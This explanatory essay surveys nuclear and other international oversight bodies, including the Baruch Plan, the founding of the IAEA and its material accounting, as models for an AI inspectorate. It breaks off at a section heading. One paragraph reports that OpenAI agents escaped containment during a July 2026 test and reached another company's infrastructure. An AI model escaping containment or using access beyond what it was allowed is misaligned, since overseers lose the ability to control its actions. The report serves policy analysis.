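# International oversight bodies for dangerous technologies: what nuclear, satellite, chemical and test-ban monitoring suggest for an AI agency

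## What an international oversight body does, and why AI policy looks to earlier ones

An international oversight body is an organisation that states set up to check whether they are keeping an agreement about a dangerous technology. The best known is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957 and based in Vienna. Its inspectors check that countries with civilian nuclear plants do not divert nuclear material to bombs. Comparable bodies watch for chemical weapons and for nuclear test explosions. No international inspectorate exists for artificial intelligence (AI). During 2026 governments and AI companies have been discussing whether to create one, usually comparing it to the IAEA.

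At the UN General Assembly in 2026, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI, up from three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). In September the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading AI developers, asked the UN Security Council for international safety standards. OpenAI's Sam Altman said that competing countries had come together before "in the face of a powerful new technology", according to The Times of Israel's *AI chiefs warn UN Security Council of security risks*. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) reports that the United States opposed a global regulatory body at the same session. In November António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, called on states to begin talks on a framework for AI risks, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety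 Framework* (2026). He wanted the framework within a year and with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

Both supporters and skeptics of an international AI agency compare it to nuclear oversight. OpenAI's leaders have proposed an authority modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) that could inspect AI systems, require audits and restrict deployment. *Look to the Skies*, a newsletter essay from Regroup Playbook, contrasts that plan with a gentler model from civil aviation. Ivonne A-Baki, a candidate to succeed António Guterres as UN secretary-general, wants states to regulate AI as they do nuclear weapons, according to Lrytas' *Kandidatė į JT vadoves* (2026). Vadim Kozyulin of the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy thinks an AI counterpart to the IAEA is unlikely because governments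 would struggle to control the technology's spread, according to Lenta.ru's *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (2026). These positions all rest partly on beliefs about how the older bodies worked, which can be checked against those bodies' long record.

### The vocabulary of inspection

Under an imaginary treaty that limits each party to 100 missiles, each government would first submit a list of its missiles and the bases where it keeps them. This list is a declaration, a state's formal report of the materials, sites or activities that an agreement covers. The other governments would then check it with satellites that photograph the bases and antennas that pick up signals from test flights. Diplomats call these instruments national technical means because each state owns and runs its own. Seismic sensors serve much the same purpose under a nuclear test ban. An on-site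 inspection goes further, with foreign or international inspectors visiting a base, routinely or at short notice, to count the missiles there.

All of these activities are monitoring, the collection of information. Verification is the subsequent judgement of whether a party is keeping the agreement. People often use the two words interchangeably, but states have sometimes separated the tasks, letting an international staff gather the data while judging compliance themselves.

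Missiles are an easy case because they aren't needed for civilian purposes, but most of the technologies that states have tried to oversee are dual-use. They have both civilian and military or otherwise harmful uses. The centrifuges that enrich uranium for a power station, for example, can enrich it further for a bomb. Banning the centrifuges would also take away the electricity, so overseers have to distinguish permitted from forbidden uses inside the same building, often with the same machines running, and satellites are of limited help with that.

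### Who runs such a body, and why it needs consent

An international oversight body usually has an assembly of all its member states at the top, which meets perhaps once a year and approves the budget. A smaller governing board meets more often and handles disputes, and a technical secretariat employs the inspectors and analysts. This lets specialists report what they found and leaves governments to decide what to do about it. In 2026, for example, the IAEA's 35-state board voted for the first time in 20 years to refer Iran to the UN Security Council for breaching its non-proliferation obligations. Iran had not accounted for its stock of enriched uranium, some of which was at 60 per cent purity (weapons need about 90), according to Shorouk News' *مدير الوكالة الدولية للطاقة الذرية يبدي مخاوفه من تزايد الانتشار النووي*.

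None of these organs can force its way into a country. Inspectors can enter only if the government has signed an agreement and lets them in when they arrive. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director-general, told the agency's assembly in 2026 that he had to withdraw his inspectors from Iran. Apart from one visit to the Bushehr power station in June, they had verified nothing on the ground there for more than six months, according to the Turkish news report *UAEA Başkanı Grossi, küresel nükleer silahlanmaya karşı uyarıda bulundu*. Syria's new government, by contrast, agreed to give inspectors access to a site at Deir ez-Zor that the IAEA had judged very likely to have been a secret reactor, as Grossi wrote in Hindustan Times' *The UN should stop trying to be everything to everyone*.

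The UN Security Council can impose sanctions on a state that refuses to comply, but any of its five permanent members can veto them. Those members include the United States and China, the two dominant AI powers. An AI body that relied on the Council for enforcement would therefore be unable to act against either country.

### The minimum about AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Developers train such a model by feeding it vast amounts of text and other data and repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, to improve its output. This takes many thousands of specialised chips working together for weeks or months in large data centres. Engineers measure the size of a training run by its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations it uses, expressed in FLOP.

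Training an AI model produces a file. A model with a trillion weights at two bytes each takes up two terabytes, which fits on a single commercial drive. Anyone who obtains the file can copy it, and Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* points out that nobody can recall the weights once they have left a provider's control. Serving the model to millions of users still takes a great deal of hardware, but running a few copies takes far less than training did. The technology is therefore conspicuous while a company is making it but easy to hide afterwards. Uranium is different because a thief cannot copy it, and a stolen kilogram leaves the original stock a kilogram short.

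### Five questions for every case

A government that admits inspectors gives up some secrecy and some freedom of action. Earlier oversight bodies differ in how much they demanded of governments and what they offered in exchange. Asking the same five questions about each body makes it possible to compare them.

1. What does the body count? Inspectors need something they can measure, such as kilograms of uranium, drums of a chemical or tremors in the ground. Where nobody can measure the danger itself, they need a stand-in, and a poor stand-in weakens everything built on it.
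2. Who may look, and where? The answer may be an international staff or only the other parties' satellites. Inspectors may have access to declared sites alone, or to places that a state never mentioned.
3. Who decides whether a state has broken the rules? A technical staff, a board of governments and a single suspicious neighbour will read the same evidence differently.
4. What do members gain? The IAEA offers help with civilian nuclear science as well as scrutiny. Grossi describes work with more than 100 countries to bring radiotherapy to people who lack it.
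5. What follows a violation? It may be a public report, the loss of benefits, sanctions, or nothing.

An oversight body can do one part of its job well and still be ineffective because it cannot do another. The IAEA has decades of experience measuring uranium, but that experience is of little use in Iran while its inspectors are outside the country.

### What a historical analogy can show

A precedent can prove that an arrangement is possible. For example, sovereign states do let foreign officials measure the uranium in their plants. A precedent can also expose a weakness in a design that looked sound on paper. But precedents are a poor guide to probabilities, because there are so few cases and none can be rerun. Historians of the failed American plan of 1946 for international control of atomic energy can point to early Cold War tension, worries about sovereignty, excessive secrecy and domestic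 politics, but they cannot test whether the plan would have succeeded without one of these. Comparing many treaties helps somewhat, and so does including proposed bodies that were never built, since looking only at those that were built makes success seem more common than it was.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 scholarly works that draw on nuclear history for advice about AI and sorts them by the problem each addresses.

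One group studies the early development of a transformative technology, and much of its work concerns secrecy. Katja Grace studied the physicist Leó Szilárd's attempts to keep research on nuclear fission out of print before the atomic bomb existed, and found that he had limited or ambiguous success at best. Toby Ord examined how Soviet spies got past security at the Manhattan Project, the wartime American bomb programme. He concluded that key ideas would leak even from an AI project with equally tight security, and that rivals would stay close behind. Zaidi and Dafoe found more reason for hope in the same era, because governments seriously considered proposals between 1944 and 1951 that would normally have seemed naive.

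In international security and strategy, Hendrycks and colleagues adapted the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction to AI. In their version, a state might hold back from a bid for dominance if it knew that rivals could sabotage its AI infrastructure. Ding's study of American cooperation with Moscow and Beijing on nuclear safety is more relevant to inspection. It found that sharing more complex safety technology put each side at greater risk of exposing sensitive information and required more trust. An AI inspectorate would face the same difficulty, because the people best able to judge a model's safety need to see much of how it works.

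The works on international institutions and agreements examine the idea of an "IAEA for AI" most closely, and they suggest that the agency is a poor blueprint. Hatz lists ten works that discuss it as a model. Proponents like its mix of standards, research, inspection and technical help. But most of the analyses also stress its limits: the IAEA has had trouble enforcing its own rules, software is harder to monitor than nuclear material, AI changes faster than institutions do, and private companies lead the field. There is also no shared alarm like that which followed the bombing of Hiroshima. Mauricio Baker is less pessimistic. He argued that AI verification might become no harder than what nuclear inspectors have already handled, if it focuses on chips and states prepare the methods and institutions early. Sastry and colleagues, who also favour controls on chips, named two differences from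 uranium. Chips are harder to detect because they are not radioactive, and the release of a trained model's weights has no direct nuclear equivalent.

The remaining area is domestic safety regulation, where authors borrow from bodies such as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. They propose that developers show in advance that certain risks are below a set threshold, and they study liability rules and accident reporting. Hatz found this literature quite optimistic. Domestic regulation is an easier task, because a national regulator can compel a company in a way that no international body can compel a state.

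Her main conclusion is that the analogy can be useful even where the two technologies differ. It supplies concepts for thinking about rivalry, identifies designs that will not work, and makes ambitious proposals respectable enough to discuss. This seems right, but her selection of works favours it. She left out writing that discusses the analogy without engaging closely with a nuclear case, so most of the 43 works she chose are by people who already thought the history worth studying. The analogy could also serve all three uses and still be a bad guide to how many inspectors to hire or what they should measure.

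### Four technologies side by side

Nuclear technology is only one possible comparison. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a study for the American research organisation RAND, examines it alongside the Internet, encryption products and genetic engineering. Vermeer chose these four because influential people were already proposing them as models for governing AI, and because they differ so much from one another. He rated the features that matter most for governance as follows.

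| Technology | Poses safety or security risks | Dual use | Hard for newcomers to enter | Has physical parts that governments can control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The Internet | No | Yes | Less so over time | Yes |
| Encryption | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Genetic engineering | Yes | No | No | Yes |

The ratings are coarse. The "No" for the Internet reflects how it looked early on, and the "No" for dual use in genetic engineering describes the policies of 1975, when scientists met at Asilomar in California to agree on safety rules for experiments with recombined DNA. But nuclear technology is the only one of the four with a "Yes" for every feature, and the only one that led to an international inspectorate.

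US export controls on encryption are a warning for AI policy. For about two decades the government treated strong encryption products as munitions and restricted their export. The restrictions probably slowed the spread of strong encryption worldwide, but determined users got it anyway, while American software firms lost business and security at home suffered. After a critical National Academies report in 1996, along with legislation and court cases, the government dismantled most of the controls within a few years. Vermeer concludes that policymakers should distrust any scheme that depends heavily on controlling the distribution of software or model weights.

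Nuclear weapons have spread less than people expected. President Kennedy feared that 15, 20 or 25 countries might have the bomb by the 1970s, but by Vermeer's count only ten have ever built or acquired it, and one of those, South Africa, gave it up. Vermeer attributes this to governments concentrating on materials, tests and delivery systems that they could monitor, though they also tried, imperfectly, to protect nuclear knowledge. He thinks something like an IAEA for AI might work if AI poses broad risks of harm, takes substantial resources to acquire and use, and depends on physical assets that someone can monitor. If people can eventually build dangerous models on ordinary computers, controlling the hardware may be impossible. AI can fit both descriptions, because a company training a frontier model resembles the nuclear case while a copied file of weights resembles encryption.

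Vermeer adds the political condition that all parties agree on the need to reduce certain risks. In 2024 he thought that accounts of AI catastrophe lacked the detail and rigour of nuclear war scenarios. There is now more evidence. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents, AI systems that act on their own over many steps, escaped containment during a test and reached the infrastructure of another company, Hugging Face. According to Biometric Update, a UN scientific panel called the incident "one of the clearest real-world warnings yet" of a path to losing control of AI. Two months later the United States, which hosts both companies that appealed to the Security Council, still opposed a global regulator. By contrast, within a year of Hiroshima, while it was the only country with the bomb, the United States proposed handing atomic energy to an international authority.

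## The Baruch Plan of 1946: international ownership of atomic energy, proposed and rejected

In November 1945 the leaders of the United States, Britain and Canada declared that there was no military defence against atomic weapons and that no country could keep a monopoly on them. A month later the Soviet Union agreed to a UN Atomic Energy Commission to study how to control the technology, and the American government needed a proposal for the commission. A committee chaired by Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, gave the work to five consultants led by David Lilienthal, the head of a public power authority in Tennessee. The others were J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the design of the bomb, and three executives from the telephone, chemical and electrical industries. In about seven weeks they produced what is usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal report. It was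 the most detailed American plan for international control, according to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), a study of what the episode can teach about governing later technologies.

### Why inspecting national plants would not be enough

In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) unanimously abandoned the obvious plan they had started from, which was to ban atomic weapons and send inspectors to check that countries complied. Because atomic energy is dual-use, a government could legally take most of the steps towards a bomb, and inspectors would have to work out what a plant's owners intended to do with its product.

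Inspection would also be an enormous job. The consultants cited an estimate that guarding one diffusion plant, which enriches uranium, would take 300 inspectors. The inspectors would check accounts and instruments, question staff of every rank, and track where scientists and probably even students were working. The consultants expected Americans to find this as obnoxious as anyone else would. They also doubted that able people would apply, since hunting for signs of bad faith offered "a motive pathetically inadequate to their immense and dreary task". An agency that only inspected would also soon fall behind the science, and its staff would struggle to look for a factory that used a principle unknown to them.

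The main worry behind the plan was rivalry between countries. If every country could run its own large reactors, each would have reason to suspect the others of preparing to cheat, and that suspicion would give it a reason to start a secret programme. Inspectors could do little about this, because the plants causing the fear would be legal.

### An authority that owns the dangerous plants

The consultants proposed to take the dangerous work away from governments. An Atomic Development Authority under the UN would own or lease the world's useful uranium and thorium deposits and do all the mining and refining. It would run the enrichment plants and the reactors that made plutonium, and it alone would do research on atomic explosives. They thought this was manageable because uranium is the only natural material that can sustain a chain reaction, and rich deposits occur only in special geological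 conditions. They included thorium because a reactor can turn it into bomb material, with some uranium to start the process.

International ownership would make violations much easier to recognise. If only the Authority may mine uranium, anyone else's mine is illegal, whatever its stated purpose. The consultants wanted such danger signals to come early enough for other countries to respond. They accepted that a government might hide a single operation, but believed nobody could hide the whole effort from mine to bomb. The Authority could also make its own work easy to check, for example by leaving a deposit in the ground if its output would be hard to audit.

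Governments and companies could do the rest under licence, including using radioactive tracers in medicine, running small research reactors and eventually generating power with "denatured" fuel, meaning uranium or plutonium mixed with other isotopes so that it would not readily explode. A country that diverted the fuel from one such power reactor might need two or three years to make a few bombs. The Authority's engineers would inspect licensed reactors while visiting to give technical advice. If the Authority suspected a site it had no right to enter, it might take its evidence to the International Court, which could ask the government to give the Authority access.

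Armed guards could offer little more than token protection against a government seizing the Authority's plants on its own soil, so the consultants wanted to spread plants and stockpiles among countries in a "strategic balance". If one government seized its share, others would have similar facilities within reach. This would protect the countries that had plants, but the rest would have to rely on those countries for protection.

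Denaturing was a weak point. According to the State Department's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946), people were questioning it within weeks of publication, and General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, convened leading scientists from the project to assess how much safety it offered. The consultants had admitted that a country could remove the denaturant with a large effort, but Zaidi and Dafoe consider even their qualified hopes misguided. The mistake mattered because the consultants classed reactors with large amounts of ordinary fuel as dangerous, so without denaturing the Authority would have had to own much more of the industry.

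### Baruch's changes and the order of steps

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to represent the United States on the UN commission, largely because Congress and conservatives would accept him. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for the Acheson-Lilienthal report and revised it with advisers who knew little about atomic matters. In his speech to the commission on 14 June, *The Baruch Plan* (Baruch, 1946), he kept the international authority but proposed giving it "managerial control or ownership" of dangerous activities. Zaidi and Dafoe interpret his plan as handing mining and refining to private industry, but the speech is less definite. Baruch wanted uranium and thorium under the Authority's "dominion" and left the form of control to vary with the deposit.

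Baruch's main addition to the original report was guaranteed punishment for violations. Governments would agree in advance on penalties for offences such as possessing a bomb, seizing one of the Authority's plants or obstructing its work. No permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to protect a violator. Baruch argued that there would be no time for a long debate, because a country that seized a plant might have a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret. The original report had relied on transparency and cooperation rather than immediate punishment, according to a history article from Los Alamos National Laboratory.

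The American proposal would have taken effect in roughly this order:

1. The United States discloses enough for other governments to understand its proposals, and they negotiate a treaty.
2. Countries ratify the treaty and create the Authority, which receives more American information. One of its earliest tasks is to survey the world's uranium and thorium and take control of them.
3. The Authority takes over dangerous activities in stages.
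4. Once controls are working and penalties are in place, the United States stops making bombs and disposes of those it has.

The Acheson-Lilienthal report left open when the United States would stop making atomic bombs. In the accompanying letter, Acheson's committee wrote only that the plan required a halt at some stage. Baruch proposed that production stop once an effective control system was in operation, but he gave no date and no test for deciding when the system was effective.

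### The Soviet counter-proposal and the votes

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed starting with disarmament. Under his *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons* (1946), countries would renounce atomic weapons. They would destroy existing stocks within three months and pass laws within six to punish violations, according to a press report in the National Library of New Zealand's *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*. Only the United States had any stocks. Two committees under the Security Council would organise the exchange of scientific information and see that countries followed the agreement, and the veto would still apply.

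Critics took this to mean that each government would be left to punish its own violations. Papers Past's *Atomic Energy Control* reports that Gromyko denied this in July, telling the commission's control committee that the Security Council could impose sanctions. But the Soviet Union would have kept its veto and could have blocked any sanctions against itself. Gromyko also told the committee that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection, and that only cooperation among nations could guarantee control.

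In December 1946, ten members of the commission voted for the American plan and none opposed it, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which observers understood as an effective veto. A system for controlling atomic energy was of little use without the country most likely to build the next bomb. Gromyko asked again for an early ban, but the report the commission adopted put the ban inside a general control treaty, according to a dispatch from the time in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*.

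Talks continued without progress. By the time the commission's third report reached the UN Security Council, the United States wanted to suspend the commission's work, and most of its members agreed. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. The UN dissolved the commission in 1952, according to Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026), a blog post that draws lessons for AI.

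### Why the plan failed

Baruch told the commission that punishment, and therefore the veto, was at the heart of the matter, but the veto clause explains little of the plan's failure. Henry Wallace, the secretary of commerce, pointed out in September 1946 that if a country broke the treaty, the others would be free to respond however they thought necessary, including by going to war, despite any veto in the Security Council. Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann made similar objections. The clause still made compromise harder, because Baruch had told the American public it was essential and had little room to drop it. Moscow wanted to keep the veto because the United States and its allies had most of the votes in the UN. Even if Baruch had conceded the point, the two sides would still have disagreed about who had to act first.

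The disagreement over the order of steps was more serious. Wallace compared the talks to a card game in which the Soviet Union held only two cards, its scientific progress and its uranium reserves, and the United States was asking to see both before deciding whether to keep playing. The United States could have quit the talks after the uranium survey with its bombs intact and a good idea of where the Soviet mines were. Gromyko's order had the opposite fault, since the Americans would have destroyed their bombs before anyone could check whether other countries were building their own.

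A list of Soviet mines and plants would also have given the United States a list of targets. Several American generals, including Curtis LeMay, favoured using force to keep the Soviet Union from getting the bomb. In 1949 the military analyst George Fielding Eliot wanted Washington to threaten atomic attacks on Soviet atomic facilities unless Moscow accepted the Baruch Plan. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine any monitoring that would have given the United States enough information without appearing to threaten the Soviet Union's existence. A better timetable might have spread the risks more evenly, but it would not have removed the risk of exposing Soviet sites to attack.

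The American monopoly made Washington less willing to compromise. Many officials wanted the bomb to offset the larger Soviet army in Europe, and they expected to stay ahead for years. Groves compared Soviet industry to an oxcart and American industry to an automobile. Secrecy hid how small the lead was, even from people who needed to know. One military plan of January 1946 assumed 196 American bombs when there were about seven. Lilienthal's group had warned that the monopoly would not last and that international control would only end it sooner. The group reported that the situation was generally expected to change profoundly within five to twenty years. The first Soviet test came less than three and a half years later.

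Stalin was no more willing to give up the bomb. After August 1945 he was fully committed to building one, and he opposed allowing foreign missions, including inspectors, on Soviet territory. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have abandoned the project. Soviet documents in the University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, followed the talks closely but did not necessarily believe an agreement was possible or even desirable. Gromyko was speaking in hindsight, and historians know less about Soviet decisions than American ones, but this is still good evidence that removing the veto clause would not have been enough to secure an agreement.

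American sincerity is harder to judge because the Americans were divided. Lilienthal's consultants seem to have believed in their plan. Baruch and his team wanted only a deal that required no substantial American compromise, and the historian Shane Maddock raises the possibility that Baruch designed his version as an "obvious propaganda ploy". The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *The Baruch Plan*, a study for Congress, describes it as an early, serious attempt at control. The proposal may have started as a serious attempt and become propaganda. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, by mid-1946 the administration had lost whatever hope it had and, like the Soviets, was negotiating for propaganda.

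Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the plan's failure was "overdetermined", meaning it had more than enough causes. They think better policymaking would probably not have saved the plan, and that success would have taken something like Stalin's death in the autumn of 1945 or military parity between the United States and the Soviet Union. This seems plausible, though they acknowledge that one large shock might have changed the outcome. They advise readers to learn from how people made decisions, not just from the result. They also warn that AI differs from the bomb, which limits the comparison. For example, a nuclear arsenal gains little strategic value once it can survive an attack and strike back, but they see no obvious point at which more advanced AI stops being useful. If they are right, countries might be even more reluctant to give up a lead in AI.

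Signore Galilei suggests that a monopoly over a dangerous technology may be far less feasible than partial, targeted enforcement. *Cold War to Code War*, by ControlAI, which campaigns for AI controls, attributes the plan's failure to countries' reluctance to give up sovereignty. Both could be right, but the events of 1946 are weak evidence that a more modest body would have succeeded. Stalin objected to inspectors as well as to international ownership, and the United States would not disarm without verification.

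### Ownership or inspection

The consultants' case for international ownership does not depend on who was involved in 1946. An international owner knows what happens in its plants because its own staff run them, and it can treat any rival plant as a violation. Inspectors in a national plant have to learn how the plant works and then judge the operators' intentions. But international ownership requires governments to give up facilities they consider vital to their security, and to accept that another member might seize the international plants on its own territory.

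Some modern plans for a jointly owned AI project would involve the same bargain, but with less time to respond if it broke down. Baruch estimated that a country that seized an atomic plant might still need a year to make a bomb. A government that copied a finished model's weights could start using them almost immediately, and spreading data centres evenly among the members would not prevent that.

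Inspection demands less of governments than international ownership does, but it leaves the dangerous plants under national control and lets the rivalry between their owners continue. When states founded the IAEA in 1957, they still chose to inspect national programmes, which Lilienthal's group had rejected as a main safeguard.

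## How the IAEA counts and inspects nuclear material

In December 1953, seven years after the UN commission voted on the American plan, President Eisenhower proposed a much more modest plan to the General Assembly. Governments with nuclear material would give some of it to a new international agency, which would store it and distribute it for use in medicine, farming and electricity generation. These governments would keep their plants and weapons. Eisenhower considered it a great advantage that this could begin before countries agreed on a worldwide inspection system, the issue on which Baruch and Gromyko had failed to agree.

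### From a speech to a model agreement

The shared store stayed small because the United States and other suppliers preferred to sell reactors and fuel directly to their customers. Negotiators kept the other half of the idea, that a country receiving nuclear help should let inspectors check how it used that help. Twelve governments, including the Soviet Union and India, prepared a draft statute, and a conference of 81 countries approved it in October 1956. Homi Bhabha, who led India's nuclear programme, objected that inspection would fall on countries that needed help, while those able to build their own plants would escape it. His objection had merit, because the Statute gave the agency no authority over a country that had neither asked for its help nor otherwise agreed to inspection.

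Japan was the first country to accept safeguards, the IAEA's system of accounts, instruments and inspections for detecting whether nuclear material is being diverted to weapons. In 1959 it asked the agency for three tonnes of natural uranium for a research reactor. The agency's first general inspection rules, in 1961, covered only small reactors. By 1968 the agency had extended them to large reactors and to the plants that make fuel or separate plutonium from used fuel. But each agreement still covered only a particular reactor or shipment, so a government could run an uninspected reactor next to an inspected one.

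The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) closed this gap for countries that joined it without nuclear weapons by requiring them to accept safeguards on all the nuclear material in their peaceful activities, including any they had produced themselves. A committee of about 50 countries then wrote the standard terms, known as the comprehensive safeguards agreement or by their document number, INFCIRC/153.

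| Step | Date | Time since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Eisenhower's speech | December 1953 | |
| IAEA Statute enters into force | July 1957 | 3 years 7 months |
| NPT opens for signature | July 1968 | 11 years |
| NPT enters into force | March 1970 | 1 year 8 months |
| IAEA adopts the model comprehensive agreement | Spring 1971 | About 1 year |

The model agreement came more than 17 years after the speech, and each country then had to negotiate its own version. The agreements covering West Germany, Italy and the other non-nuclear members of the European Community did not enter into force until 1977. The technical rules took about a year to write. Most of the delay came before governments agreed that inspection should cover everything.

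### What countries got in return

Countries without nuclear weapons promised in the NPT not to acquire them and agreed to inspections. In return, the treaty recognised their right to civilian nuclear technology and committed members to sharing it. The five countries that had tested a bomb before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) had to promise, if they joined, not to help others get the bomb and to negotiate towards disarmament, with no deadline. The treaty did not require them to accept inspections.

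West Germany and Japan complained that inspectors might learn commercial secrets in their plants while American competitors went uninspected. The United States and Britain responded in 1967 by offering to open their civilian plants to inspection, and all five nuclear-weapon states later signed voluntary agreements. These agreements are much weaker because the agency checks only selected facilities and the government can withdraw material from safeguards. In 2024 the agency reached conclusions about only ten facilities across the five countries, according to a table published by the Japan Atomic Energy Agency (JAEA). The same worries about secrets shaped INFCIRC/153, which normally confines routine inspectors to agreed "strategic points" inside a plant and requires the agency to use no more effort than it needs.

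The IAEA expected to have €129.1 million for technical cooperation in 2026, according to *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025). The largest share, €35.2 million, was for human health, and only €6.9 million was for nuclear power. About 150 countries and territories receive this help, so the average is under €1 million each. Such sums seem very unlikely to have persuaded any government to give up the option of building a nuclear bomb.

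Access to the nuclear market was probably worth more. The NPT forbids its members to supply nuclear material or specialised equipment to a country without nuclear weapons unless safeguards cover the material. Each country that accepted inspection also gained some assurance about its neighbours. But trade in civilian technology could also help a country make a nuclear explosive. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear explosion in a reactor that Canada had supplied in the 1950s. India had promised to use the reactor peacefully, but the IAEA did not inspect it.

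Developing countries still argue about what they get from the agency. It pays for inspection mainly from its regular budget, which members must fund, but relies on voluntary contributions for most technical help. In February 2026 the G-77 and China, a bloc of developing countries, called for a regular budget that gives equal importance to each of the agency's main tasks, including promoting peaceful uses of nuclear technology. Developing countries did win a discount on the cost of inspection. The IAEA's *Scale of Assessment of Member States' Contributions towards the Regular Budget* (2025) sorts its 180 members into those with a history of partial relief from safeguards costs, those paying the ordinary rate, and 32 that pay extra to make up the difference. The agency has been phasing out the relief since 2006, and the last group still receiving it now pays 88 per cent of its ordinary share.

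### How much material, and how soon

NTI's *Understanding IAEA Safeguards* gives the aim of safeguards as the "timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material". The agency defines both "timely" and "significant" with numbers. A significant quantity is the approximate amount of material from which the agency can't rule out someone making a bomb. It allows for losses during manufacturing, so it is not the smallest amount that could explode. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity:" What It Is and What It Isn't* reproduces the current values from the agency's 2022 glossary. The table below pairs them with the agency's timeliness goals, the periods within which it hopes to detect a diversion.

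| Material | Significant quantity | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg of plutonium | 1 month |
| Highly enriched uranium (at least 20% uranium-235) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 1 month |
| Plutonium in spent reactor fuel | 8 kg of plutonium | 3 months |
| Uranium below 20% uranium-235 | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 1 year |

The uranium figures include only uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. At the 4 per cent enrichment typical of power-station fuel, 1,875 kg of uranium contains 75 kg of uranium-235.

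The deadlines are shorter for material that is closer to being usable in a bomb. They are based on an estimate of how long a government would need to turn the material into weapon components. According to the glossary passage in the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, the agency assumes that the government has already built and tested everything else, including the necessary plants and the bomb's non-nuclear parts. This assumption is suitably pessimistic, but the agency estimates that converting plutonium or highly enriched uranium that is already metal would take only seven to ten days, well short of the one-month deadline. A government that was ready could therefore finish a bomb before the next scheduled check.

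Critics also argue that the quantities are too large. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kg of plutonium, and the American physicist Thomas Cochran has long argued that a competent designer could build one with much less. If he is right, someone could take enough for a bomb without reaching the amount that inspections are designed to detect. Lower thresholds would require more inspections and more accurate measurements, and measuring accurately enough is a serious problem at large plants.

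### From the declaration to the inspection

Under a safeguards agreement, a government first declares all the nuclear material it holds that the agreement covers, then regularly reports what has arrived, left or changed form. It needs a national accounting office to do this, and plant operators must keep records that inspectors can check. The IAEA therefore does little of the original measuring, which helps it cover the whole world with a few hundred inspectors, about as many as Lilienthal's consultants thought a single enrichment plant might need.

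Before a new plant receives any nuclear material, the government also sends the agency the plant's design, which covers the layout, the capacity, the route the material takes and the points where the operator will measure it. Inspectors then walk through the building with the drawings and look for differences, a process called design information verification. It helps to do this during construction, while they can still see the pipes. An undeclared pipe that bypassed the measuring tank would make every later account unreliable, even if the operator kept careful records. Inspectors return over the life of the plant to look for changes. Some designs need years of preparation. The agency's current plans include a Japanese factory for plutonium-bearing fuel and deep repositories for spent fuel in Finland and Sweden, where the fuel will be hard to measure again once it is underground.

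The agency divides each plant into areas and keeps a separate account for each. This is material balance accounting, and it works much like a shop's stocktake:

Material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

For example, a storage facility starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 200 kg and ships 180 kg. According to its records, 520 kg should remain. If the operator measures 517 kg, 3 kg is unaccounted for. The difference could be due to theft, a measurement error, a bookkeeping mistake or material stuck inside the equipment.

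The accounts are simpler at an ordinary power reactor, because the fuel comes in sealed assemblies with serial numbers. Inspectors can count them and easily tell if one is missing. Accounting is much harder at plants that handle uranium or plutonium as liquid, gas or powder, because there are no separate items to count and every figure depends on a measurement.

Between visits, the agency relies on seals and cameras. After checking a container, inspectors close it with a seal that nobody should be able to open or replace without leaving a trace. If the seal is intact at the next visit, they don't have to measure the contents again. Cameras cover places such as spent-fuel ponds, where operators have to move material during normal work. Neither device can stop a theft. If a camera fails or someone breaks a seal, inspectors may have to re-measure everything the camera or seal covered. In 2025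 the agency verified more than 24,000 seals and maintained nearly 1,400 cameras, according to a video described in Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). The agency also bought more than 2,800 commercial satellite images.

During an inspection, the visitors compare the plant's records with the government's reports, count items, and measure some of them with radiation detectors. They send small samples to laboratories for more accurate analysis. They don't measure everything, so they choose items at random and use statistics to decide how many they need. Suppose a store holds 500 cans with 2 kg of plutonium in each. A thief who wanted one significant quantity would have to empty four. The number of cans to test is approximately

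n = N × (1 − β^(1/r))

where N is the number of cans, r is the number the thief emptied, and β is the chance of missing all of them that the inspectors are willing to accept. For a 90 per cent chance of testing at least one empty can, β is 0.1 and the inspectors need to test about 219. For a 50 per cent chance they need about 80. A careful thief might take a little from every can instead. A quick radiation reading could miss this, so inspectors also have to measure some cans very accurately.

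INFCIRC/153 limits how much routine inspection a government must accept. For a plant that handles plutonium, the yearly maximum is 30 × √E person-days, where E is the plant's stock or yearly throughput of plutonium in kilograms, whichever is larger. Because of the square root, the limit only doubles when a plant handles four times as much plutonium.

### Why accounting fails at a large plutonium plant

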